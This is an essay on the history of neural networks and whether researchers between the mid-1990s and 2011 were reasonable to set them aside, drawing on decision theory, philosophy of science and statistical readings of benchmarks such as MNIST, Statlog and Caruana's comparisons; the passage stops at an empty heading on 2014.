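# Was it reasonable to discount the early successes of neural networks?

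## What neural networks had achieved and what the field preferred

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of these connections, called weights. Neural networks now underlie most of what people call artificial intelligence. But from the mid-1990s to about 2011, most researchers in machine learning, the field that builds programs by fitting them to data, thought other methods had overtaken neural networks. During those years, neural networks held records on standard tests, and banks used them to read cheques.

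### Training error and test error

To train a program to recognise handwritten digits, researchers adjust it until it correctly labels most of a training set, a collection of images with the right answers attached. The share it still gets wrong is its training error. A low training error proves little, because a program that had merely stored the images would have a training error of zero. Researchers therefore also measure the test error, the share of mistakes on a test set of images that were not used in training. MNIST, a collection of digits that comes up often in this history, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a program that mislabels 110 of the test images has a test error of 1.1 per cent.

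LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, gave a rule of thumb for the gap between the two errors:

test error − training error ≈ k × (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h measures the capacity of the method (roughly, how wide a range of patterns it can fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap between training and test error. More capacity usually lowers the training error but widens the gap, so for a given amount of data the test error is lowest at some intermediate capacity. Neural networks had many weights and often few examples, so on this account they looked likely to generalize poorly.

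### Networks, backpropagation and convolution

Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Early networks, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron from the late 1950s, had a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns such a network could recognise. Hidden layers between input and output remove that limit, but they make the network harder to train. A weight in the middle affects the output only through many other units, so it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it.

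Backpropagation trains a neural network by running an example through it and measuring the error at the output. It then works back from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how a small change in each weight would change the error. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle over thousands or millions of examples. Control theorists had the basic idea in the early 1960s. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, a 1986 article in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showcased backpropagation as a way to train networks with hidden layers.

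A convolutional network is a neural network for images. Its early layers consist of small filters, each covering a patch of a few pixels, and the network applies the same filter with the same weights at every position. A stroke that helps to identify a 7 can therefore be detected equally well in one corner or another. Further layers blur the exact positions and combine simple features into larger ones. Sharing weights also reduces their number. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit recognisers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, described a convolutional network, LeNet 1, that had about 3,000 free parameters and a test error of 1.7 per cent on the MNIST digits. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, had about 123,300 weights and did about equally well, with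 an error of 1.6 per cent.

### The rivals

The support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. When no straight boundary separates them, the method in effect maps the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, for instance one that includes the products of pixel values, and looks for a flat boundary there. It does not have to compute the new coordinates, because it classifies a new input using only a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, between that input and certain training examples, called support vectors. Methods that use such a measure are called kernel methods. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik developed the first SVMs, also at Bell Labs, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended them to classes that overlap. On MNIST, the extended version had an error rate of 1.1 per cent, against 0.7 per cent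 for the best network in the 1995 comparison, but its design, unlike that of the convolutional networks, did not use the fact that the inputs were images.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each of which sorts a case by a series of simple questions about its features. A random forest grows its trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Boosting trains models in sequence and concentrates the training of later ones on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It also works with models other than trees, and the 0.7 per cent network at Bell Labs was a boosted combination of three convolutional networks.

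Graphical models represent a problem as a set of variables linked by probabilities. For example, a disease makes a symptom more likely, so observing the symptom raises the probability of the disease. Judea Pearl's 1988 book set out one important kind, the Bayesian network. The hidden Markov model, long the standard tool for speech, is also a graphical model. It treats an utterance as a chain of unseen states, with a probability of passing from each state to the next.

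### The early successes

LeCun, a French engineer who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, joined Bell Labs in October 1988 and received a set of handwritten digits taken from zip codes on American mail. In a 2026 interview with Tom Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, he recalled that the dataset was huge for its time and said that his convolutional networks were beating every earlier result on it within two months. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) used 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing, plus some printed ones. The network's error rate was 1 per cent when it could reject about 9 per cent of the digits as too uncertain to classify. It worked almost directly from the pixel images, whereas engineers usually designed by hand the features that a classifier would use.

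Cheques were a harder problem because a machine has to find the amount and cut it into characters before it can recognise them, and a wrong cut produces scraps of ink that resemble digits. The Bell Labs group built a system in which a convolutional network, LeNet-5, scored many possible ways of cutting up the amount, and a further stage chose the most plausible overall reading. They trained the stages together, so errors in the final reading also adjusted the recogniser's weights. After field trials, NCR, a maker of banking equipment, began using the technology in its cheque-reading machines in 1996.

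Sources disagree on how many cheques the system read. LeCun and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1998 paper that it read several million a day, but in the introduction that it read millions a month, at several banks across the United States. Cade Metz, in a book quoted by Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, wrote that it at one point read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the country. Even the lowest figure implies daily commercial use. Neural networks were also in commercial use outside Bell Labs. According to LeCun and colleagues, a large proportion of the commercial systems then on sale for reading printed or written characters relied on networks trained with backpropagation.

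Neural networks played a smaller part in speech recognition. A network could serve as one component of a recogniser. It scored each basic speech sound that a short window of the sound signal might contain, and a search procedure then found the most likely sequence of words. The main line of commercial work used hidden Markov models, which an IBM group had developed since the 1970s. The dictation programs sold to the public by the end of the 1990s, such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking, came from that tradition.

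Other results came from research laboratories. In the mid-1990s, Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade at Carnegie Mellon University built a face detector that passed small networks over every part of a photograph. At IBM, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself.

The last success on this list came well after neural networks had gone out of fashion, and it did not involve convolution. In the autumn of 2003, a workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) ran a contest in feature selection, the problem of finding the few informative measurements among thousands of useless ones. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues reported in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that 78 research groups took part over 13 weeks. The five data sets came from cancer-related mass spectrometry, drug discovery, text, digit recognition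 and an artificial puzzle. The drug set had 100,000 features and 800 training examples, and the mass spectrometry set had 10,000 features and only 100 training examples. The organisers hid what the data were and mixed in random, uninformative features.

Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. They first cut the features down to a few hundred at most, then applied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks with different weights. They combined these with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a new way of grouping cases into a hierarchy, for which they also used the unlabelled test data, as the rules allowed. In the final round their average error across the five sets was 6.48 per cent, compared with 7.78 for the best entry from any other team. The networks seem to have performed well even without the trees, because Neal's entries labelled as Bayesian neural networks alone took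 second and third place.

The winners were clearly more accurate, but a contest like this cannot separate a method from the people using it. Guyon and colleagues noted that several groups had used the same classifier, such as an SVM, with significantly different results, and suspected that the choice of settings had mattered a good deal. Most contestants had preferred other methods, and seven of the nine leading teams that the organisers tabulated used kernel methods. *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies* reports that one SVM team finished third as a group and won one of the data sets. The foreword to the contest's book, *Feature Extraction*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues (2006), pictured the winners' supporters looking for proof that the victory "was not a fluke" and called the matter by no means settled.

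### Decline and return

Neural networks were still fashionable in the mid-1990s. In 1994 the head of the artificial intelligence group at Manchester University, quoted in Communications of the ACM, counted them as the most recent of the field's three or so "islands of success", and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 textbook. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the previous five years, which puts the change at about 1998. They added that by 2000 papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted at NIPS. LeCun told Mitchell that by the time the cheque paper appeared, in 1998, everybody in the community had lost interest, and that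 kernel methods and Bayesian networks had made neural networks a "topic of mockery". He is not a neutral witness, but Simard and his colleagues described the same loss of favour while it was still going on.

AT&T's decision to split itself up in 1996 divided the group that had succeeded with cheques. The engineers who had turned the recogniser into a product went to one of the new companies, the researchers stayed with AT&T, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, LeCun said, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He worked for about five years on compressing scanned documents and returned to neural networks only in 2002. As late as the autumn of 2008, a contributor to Understanding AI took Princeton's artificial intelligence course and came away with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

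A minority kept working on neural networks through these years. Hinton led a group in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio one in Montreal, Jürgen Schmidhuber one in Lugano, and LeCun one at New York University from 2003. In industry, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2003 a convolutional network with 0.4 per cent error on MNIST, as far as they knew the best result to that date.

Neural networks recovered between roughly 2006 and 2012. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had funded a programme under Hinton that brought the scattered groups together, and LeCun has said that its explicit aim was to revive the field's interest. In 2006 Hinton and his collaborators published a way to train deep networks, which have several hidden layers, one layer at a time. The groups began to call their subject "deep learning", partly because the old name invited ridicule, and in 2007 their workshop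 alongside NIPS drew hundreds of people. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students, working with Microsoft, matched within months a speech recognition system that the company had developed for more than a decade. SVMs won the first two rounds of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, in 2010 and 2011. A convolutional network from Hinton's group won the third, in October 2012, by a margin that ended the argument for most people in computer vision.

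Researchers who set neural networks aside between the mid-1990s and 2011 could see the cheque readers, the digit-recognition records and, from 2003, the NIPS contest. Was their judgement reasonable given the evidence they had, and could they have observed anything that showed whether these were early signs of wide success or isolated results?

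## What "reasonable" and "discounting" mean

Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by the evidence available at the time, regardless of the outcome. Someone who stakes their savings on a coin toss has made a bad bet even if they win. Likewise, the later success of neural networks does not show that the researchers who set them aside in 1998 reasoned badly. The available evidence includes what a researcher could have found out with little effort, for instance by training a network on more data. The evidence also grew from year to year, so a judgement that was reasonable in 1998 may have been unreasonable by 2010.

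A decision can be reasonable without being right. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions on a scale that included "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" and "incorrect, but not unreasonable". On such a scale, two researchers with the same evidence could reasonably make opposite choices about neural networks.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

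Knowing how things turned out distorts judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how probable an outcome looked beforehand. Outcome bias leads them to rate a decision by its result, even when they know what the odds were at the time.

Fischhoff reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of them it was false. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage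 points on average. English-speaking students who had not been told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a remark that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78 on average, and those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. Knowing that neural networks later succeeded may likewise make the cheque readers of the 1990s look like a clear signal today.

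Fischhoff then tested whether people could set a known outcome aside. He told 80 students what had happened and asked them to answer as if they did not know. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In another experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Anyone who now asks what a reviewer could have seen in 1998 has to set aside later events in much the same way.

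Researchers who repeated these experiments got mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all their comparisons. Psychologists have found the bias in many other settings, so its existence is less doubtful than its size in a particular case.

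Baron and Hershey removed the uncertainty about the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 to 3. One case concerned a man of 55 with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The physician's decision to operate got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, but those seven had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

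Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, and it was still 0.64 among people who thought outcomes should not count.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the case of neural networks, because participants also learned how the rejected option would have turned out. For example, a man might choose a guaranteed 200 dollars over an 80 per cent chance of 300 dollars, and then learn what the gamble would have paid. Participants rated such choices about 5 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the rejected gamble would have lost. Researchers who chose support vector machines in 1998 are like the man whose rejected gamble would have won.

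Outcomes can still help us judge past decisions. Baron and Hershey pointed out that if we do not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was poor. We can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. So the rise of neural networks is a good reason to search the record for signs that researchers missed. Whether a sign was strong enough to act on depends on what other explanations fit it at the time. Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so it is safer to date each piece of evidence and leave out whatever came after the decision being judged.

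### Four kinds of discounting

To discount a result is to give it less weight than its face value suggests. With neural networks the word can mean any of these:

- **Belief:** thinking it improbable that neural networks would come to lead machine learning.
- **Choice of method:** using something else for the problem at hand.
- **Resources:** giving work on neural networks little money and few staff.
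- **Review:** rejecting papers because they used neural networks.

The method someone uses can easily differ from the one they expect to do best in the long run. Suppose a drug company in 2000 had 800 labelled compounds and needed predictions within a month. It had good reason to use whichever method within its budget made the fewest errors on similar data. That might have been a support vector machine, even if the company expected neural networks to win once data became plentiful. Similarly, a bank in 1996 could have bought a cheque reader that used a convolutional network while expecting some other method to overtake it within ten years. A benchmark result is stronger evidence about which method to use today than about which will do best later, because later performance also depends on how much each method would gain from more data and compute. How much one success should raise expectations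 for neural networks depends on how much more likely that success would be if they were going to become widely useful than if they were not.

Funding decisions depend on more than the chance of success. An oil company drills some wells that will probably be dry, because one that produces oil will pay for the others. Likewise, a funder who gives neural networks a 10 per cent chance of success can have good reason to support a few groups, depending on what success would be worth and how many people already work on neural networks. Conversely, if 200 groups already work on kernel methods, one more may add very little, however promising the methods are.

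Of the forms of discounting, review depends least on beliefs about a method's future. A reviewer has to decide whether a paper's claims are correct, new and useful. Suppose a reviewer who gives neural networks a 5 per cent chance of ever leading the field receives a paper that reports a lower test error on handwritten digits and describes every setting. That estimate has no bearing on whether the error was measured properly. If networks often give results that vary from run to run, the reviewer can fairly ask for more runs, and an editor with limited space can consider how many readers care about the subject. But neither reason supports a rule against the method, which would also keep out of print the results that could change reviewers' minds. Simard and colleagues' remark about acceptance suggests that reviewers at NIPS may have penalised the words "neural networks" in a title. If they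 did, a low estimate of the method's chances would not have justified it.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a related distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best account available, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see how far it will go. He applied both ideas to research traditions, which are families of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. According to Von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a tradition if its power to solve problems is growing faster than any rival's. A young tradition that has solved few problems can therefore be worth pursuing if it is improving fast.

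The rule fits the neural networks of the 1990s only loosely. Their error rate on handwritten digits kept falling into the 2000s, but kernel methods were also advancing. A researcher who counted digit errors and one who counted new theorems could disagree about which tradition was progressing faster. The rule also leaves open how many years to measure over. Laudan did not offer his theory mainly as a guide to conduct. In *Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to his critics, he wrote that his central question was whether science is what he claimed it to be, whereas they were asking whether it ought to be.

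Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, objected to the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it. He argued that a scientist who wants true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory as well as believe it, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to produce more falsehood. Pursuing the weaker theory begins to look rational only when the scientist belongs to a community whose other members are working on the stronger one. The objection applies less to methods than to theories, because a neural network is not true or false, and a group that fails to make one work on photographs may still learn something about why.

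Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, judged science by its research programmes. Like Laudan's traditions, these descend from Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes as a unit that could persist through minor changes of theory. For Lakatos, a programme is progressive while it predicts new facts that observation then confirms, and it stagnates when it only explains facts after others have found them. He thought no single experiment could decide whether a programme succeeds or fails, and called one part of his main essay "the end of instant rationality". Because a stagnating programme can recover, he thought a scientist could rationally stay with it as long as they were honest about its record. But he also wrote that journals could refuse its defenders' papers and foundations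 could refuse them money.

Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard of this kind has no force without a time limit. If it is rational to wait five years for a recovery, it is hard to say why it would be irrational to wait six. In 1998, a loyal supporter of neural networks and a funder who had given up on them could both have claimed to be following Lakatos. It is also doubtful that the programme was stagnating in Lakatos's sense, since the networks kept setting records in digit recognition after they went out of fashion.

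### Dividing researchers between programmes

Kitcher asked how a whole scientific community should divide its work. Alfred Wegener had proposed that the continents move, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists' calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move them. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher argued that this was better for geology than if everyone had dropped it, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational.

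An invented example shows how the reasoning works in numbers. Thirty research groups must choose between programme A, which they give a probability (their credence) of 0.8 of being sound, and programme B, which they give 0.1. At most one of the two is sound. If k groups work on a sound programme, it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−k/10), so ten groups have a 63 per cent chance and thirty have 95 per cent. Groups on an unsound programme always fail. With n groups on A and the rest on B, the chance that the community succeeds is

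0.8 × (1 − exp(−n/10)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−(30 − n)/10))

Each additional group on a programme adds less than the one before it. The best split is therefore the point where moving a group from A to B would lose as much as it gains:

0.08 × exp(−n/10) = 0.01 × exp(−(30 − n)/10)

n = 15 + 5 × ln 8 ≈ 25.4

Kitcher's general formula for curves of this shape gives the same answer. In whole groups, the best split is 25 on A and 5 on B, so a programme with an eighth of its rival's credence still gets a sixth of the groups. This split raises the chance of success only modestly, from 76.0 per cent with everyone on A to 77.4 per cent. But if B turns out to be the sound programme, having five groups on it raises the community's chance of success from zero to 39 per cent.

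The split depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Groups on A | Groups on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 |
| Success with B is worth three times as much | 20 | 10 |
| Credence in B is 0.03 | 30 | 0 |
| There are only 20 groups | 20 | 0 |
| There are 60 groups | 40 | 20 |
| Progress is slow until many groups join, and a programme needs all 30 to reach its full chance | 30 | 0 |

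The last row uses another of Kitcher's curves, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If neural networks needed a large community to succeed, assigning only a few groups to them would have been a waste. A low credence in neural networks could therefore justify assigning them anything from no groups to a third of the field, depending on how much people valued success and how quickly they thought extra effort would make it more likely.

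The example also assumes that someone chooses for the whole community. Kitcher suggested that ambition might divide the work instead, since a scientist who wants a prize has a reason to leave a crowded programme. In this example, ambition would not be enough if success on A and B earned equal credit. With all thirty groups on A, each has a one-in-thirty share of a 76 per cent chance of success, or about 2.5 per cent. A group that moved to B alone would have a chance of about 1 per cent, so it would gain only if success there earned more than about 2.7 times as much credit. Without such a reward, B would depend on a funder who considered the whole community's chances, or on a few people as stubborn as du Toit.

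In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that models like Kitcher's require every scientist to know what all the others are working on. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards and equal chances of eventual success. The harder project needed more people. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain distance. When that distance fell to about half of what was needed to see everyone, most of them chose the easier project. When it fell to less than a third, nobody worked on the harder one. Real scientists may crowd together even more if they also copy earlier choices instead of weighing their own evidence, which economists call an information cascade.

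The example also ignores the practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* points to this difficulty and so stresses training and recruitment. A field that stops teaching a method cannot quickly return to it when the evidence changes. That is a reason to keep a few groups on B even when the calculation for a single year would assign it none.

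## Small benchmarks and comparisons that ranked neural networks in the middle

The most practical argument against neural networks was that, on the benchmarks of the time, they were at best about as accurate as simpler methods, which trained faster and needed less attention.

A middling ranking was a good reason to discount neural networks only if the tests were large enough to tell a better method from an equal one, the networks got a fair trial, and the test problems resembled the problems that mattered or soon would. Both sides accepted that standard networks performed about as well as other methods that treat the input as a plain list of numbers. Simard and colleagues, who were arguing for neural networks, wrote this in 2003 and claimed an advantage only for convolutional networks.

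### What 10,000 test images can show

Simard and colleagues' convolutional network had an error rate of 0.4 per cent on MNIST, while the best SVM they listed had 0.6 per cent. On the 10,000 test images, that is about 40 mistakes compared with about 60.

The test images are a sample of all the digits people might write, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different counts. If a classifier has a true error rate p and faces n images, its number of mistakes varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)):

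network: √(10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996) ≈ 6.3

SVM: √(10,000 × 0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 7.7

difference: √(6.3² + 7.7²) ≈ 10

The gap of 20 mistakes is therefore about two standard errors. If the two classifiers were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 22 tries. The error rates are also rounded, so 0.4 per cent can mean 35 to 45 mistakes and 0.6 per cent can mean 55 to 65. The true gap could be anywhere from one to three standard errors.

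This calculation treats the two sets of mistakes as independent, but both classifiers read the same 10,000 images. A paired test takes that into account. It ignores every image that both classifiers read correctly and every image that both misread, and counts only those on which one was right and the other wrong. If the classifiers are equally good, these images should split about evenly, like the tosses of a fair coin. With s mistakes in common, the network alone is wrong on 40 − s images and the SVM alone on 60 − s, and the gap in standard errors is

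20 / √(100 − 2s)

| Mistakes in common | Only the network wrong | Only the SVM wrong | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 4.5 |

Different classifiers tend to misread the same badly written digits, so the evidence for the network was probably stronger than two standard errors. How much stronger can't be calculated from the published error rates, because that takes a list of the images each classifier misread. In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never released. Error rates on these digits were slightly higher, but the order of the classifiers mostly held, which Yadav and Bottou credited to comparing them on the same digits.

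Neither test accounts for chance in training. A network starts from random weights, so a second run may make a few more or fewer mistakes. Simard's team had also enlarged its training set with elastic distortions that imitate the wobble of a hand, while the SVM had learned from simpler distortions such as shifts. When trained with the simpler kind, the convolutional network also had an error of 0.6 per cent. On MNIST in 2003, then, a convolutional network was at least as good as the best SVM, and probably a little better.

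Many other data sets of the period were much smaller than MNIST and had much higher error rates. It takes about 2,400 test cases to separate error rates of 15 and 13 per cent by two standard errors, if the mistakes are independent.

### Statlog

The largest public comparison of the early 1990s was Statlog, a European Community project led by Daimler-Benz. It ran about 20 methods on about 20 data sets, from credit records to satellite images (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, 1994). Its rules were strict for the time. People tuning a method could look only at the training data, and in the first phase a less expert user at another site repeated each procedure.

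The project used the name Backprop for an ordinary network without convolution, trained with backpropagation. The table gives Backprop's results on six of the data sets. Nearest neighbour gives a new case the label of the most similar training cases, and a discriminant is a classical statistical formula for drawing a boundary between classes.

| Data set | Cases | Numbers per case | Backprop, training error | Backprop, test error | Backprop's place | Lowest test error |
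|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shrunk to 4 × 4 | 9,000 training, 9,000 test | 16 | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8th of 23 | 4.7% (nearest neighbour) |
| The same digits, as 40 mixtures of pixels | 9,000 training, 9,000 test | 40 | 4.1% | 4.9% | 6th of 21 | 2.0% (nearest neighbour) |
| Printed capital letters | 15,000 training, 5,000 test | 16 | 32.3% | 32.7% | 19th of 21 | 6.4% (kernel density estimate) |
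| Vehicle silhouettes | 846 in all | 18 | 16.8% | 20.7% | 5th of 23 | 15.0% (quadratic discriminant) |
| Credit management | 15,000 training, 5,000 test | 7 | 2.0% | 2.3% | joint 4th of 21 | 2.0% (two methods) |
| Australian credit cards | 690 in all | 14 | 8.7% | 15.4% | 11th of 21 | 13.1% (decision tree) |

Backprop ranked first on none of the 22 data sets in the final analysis and in the top five on four. It came 11th of 23 in a combined ranking on five object-recognition problems. It had no result on one of the five, a set of chromosome images, which probably lowered its rank. In the credit ranking, at least, the organisers scored a missing result as if the method had always guessed the most common class.

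Some of these rankings mean very little. On the Australian credit data, where each of the 690 applicants served once as a test case, Backprop came 11th but made only about 16 more mistakes than the winner. That difference is roughly 1.2 standard errors, too small to separate first place from eleventh. *Statlog Datasets*, an online collection of results on the same data, warns that many published figures, including Statlog's, are single numbers without a standard deviation. A companion page, *Datasets used for classification*, adds that repeating a test on the same data with a different split into training and test cases may give a different answer.

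Chance cannot explain the result on letters, because 5,000 test cases are plenty to separate error rates of 32.7 and 6.4 per cent. The network also mislabelled 32.3 per cent of the letters it had trained on, almost the same as its error on new letters, so it had not learned even the training set well. This suggests that its capacity was too low or that training stopped too early. A bigger network or a longer run might have helped, but more data of the same kind would have done little. Both digit results also show a high training error with a test error just above it. Michie and colleagues wrote that Backprop should have done better on the smaller digit set, and guessed that it had got stuck in a poor solution or had too little time to train.

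A better run would have needed a lot of computing time. Training on the letters had already taken about 77 hours on the standard workstation, while nearest neighbour needed 15 seconds to set up and about 36 minutes to classify the test cases. On the vehicle silhouettes, Backprop took four hours for each of nine rounds of training, and the quadratic discriminant took about four minutes and made fewer mistakes. Michie and colleagues asked whether a network offered any advantage that justified so much extra effort, which was a fair question for somebody choosing a method in 1994.

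The Statlog researchers judged neural networks much more favorably overall than these rankings suggest. They wrote that "with care" neural networks performed very well, and gave the best or nearly the best predictions in almost all cases except the data sets where some mistakes were penalized more than others. This judgment covered several methods besides Backprop. One of them, DIPOL92, which first separates each pair of classes with a flat boundary, reached the top five on 12 of the 22 data sets, more often than any other method. But the researchers described it as a hybrid that they could equally have listed under statistics. Whether neural networks came near the top of Statlog or in the middle therefore depends on which methods count as neural networks.

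Statlog tested no SVMs or boosted trees and predated random forests, so it could not show that networks had lost to any of these methods. When neural networks went out of fashion around 1998, the best-known direct comparison of networks and SVMs was Bell Labs' work on handwritten digits. The best network beat the SVMs there, so anyone who switched to SVMs at that point needed a reason other than a record of better scores.

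### The comparisons of 2006 and 2008

Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) made the next comparison on this scale in *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They tested ten methods, now including SVMs, random forests and boosted trees, on eleven two-class problems and scored them on eight measures. They also tried calibrating each method, which means adjusting its outputs to work as probabilities. Calibrated boosted trees came first and random forests second, followed by bagged trees (another ensemble), SVMs and neural networks.

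Rich Caruana himself listed the weaknesses of this work two years later, in a paper with two other colleagues at Cornell. Every method had learned from only 5,000 training cases, although one of the problems had more than 500,000. Each case was described by at most 200 numbers, called attributes, and the average across problems was about 50. The eight measures were so closely correlated that using all of them may have given a false impression of certainty.

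Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, therefore used larger problems. The eleven problems had between 761 and 685,569 attributes and between 2,200 and 120,000 training cases. The tasks included recognising spam, predicting whether a person would give money to a charity, and using a film's other credits to predict whether the voice actor Mel Blanc had worked on it. They scored accuracy, the quality of the predicted probabilities, and how well a method ranked positive cases above negative ones. On each problem they divided a method's score by the median score of all ten methods, so 1 is a typical result.

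Random forests came first with an average of 1.0102, followed by neural networks with 1.0039 and boosted trees and SVMs, tied at 1.0031. Neural networks did well on all three measures, though they were not first or second on any of them and were fifth on accuracy. To test how much the ranking depended on the choice of problems, Caruana and colleagues ranked the methods on 20,000 random sets of eleven problems, drawn from their list with repeats allowed. Random forests came first in 73 per cent of the draws. Neural networks came first in 5 per cent and fifth or lower in 22 per cent. The researchers called second place an apparent three-way tie between neural networks, boosted trees and SVMs.

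In his talk *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, Caruana asked whether SVMs had replaced neural nets. The accuracy results in both comparisons gave little sign that they had. The tie was no better a reason to do without neural networks than to do without SVMs, unless SVMs were easier to use or better understood, and there was some case that they were.

The networks in the 2008 comparison were also small, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units each. The ordinary network that Simard's team had trained on MNIST five years earlier had 800. Caruana's team had practical reasons to limit computation, since a single setting of some methods could take days or weeks to run on some of the data sets. The team also limited SVMs with curved boundaries to 30 minutes of training per setting.

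One of the eleven problems was a two-class version of MNIST. Caruana's team kept the usual 10,000 test images but asked only whether a digit was below 5. Converted back into error rates, the scores are about 2.0 per cent for nearest neighbour, which did best, 2.7 for the neural network and 3.0 for the SVM. A program that identifies the digit also determines whether it is below 5, so Simard's convolutional network, with 0.4 per cent error on the ten-way problem, would have made at most a fifth of the winner's mistakes. Unlike the entrants, it was trained with labels that named the exact digit and with distorted copies of the images. Even so, the difference is very large for a data set on which the published table ranks neural networks in the middle.

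Adding the convolutional network would hardly have changed the overall ranking. It would have raised the neural networks' accuracy score on that problem from 1.005 to about 1.029, and their average over all eleven problems from 0.9999 to 1.0021, roughly level with fourth place. Most methods already classified 97 in 100 images correctly, so cutting the remaining mistakes by four-fifths barely raises a score based on the ratio of accuracies. A method with a huge advantage on one kind of problem and none elsewhere would have looked average.

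### The same answer in 2014

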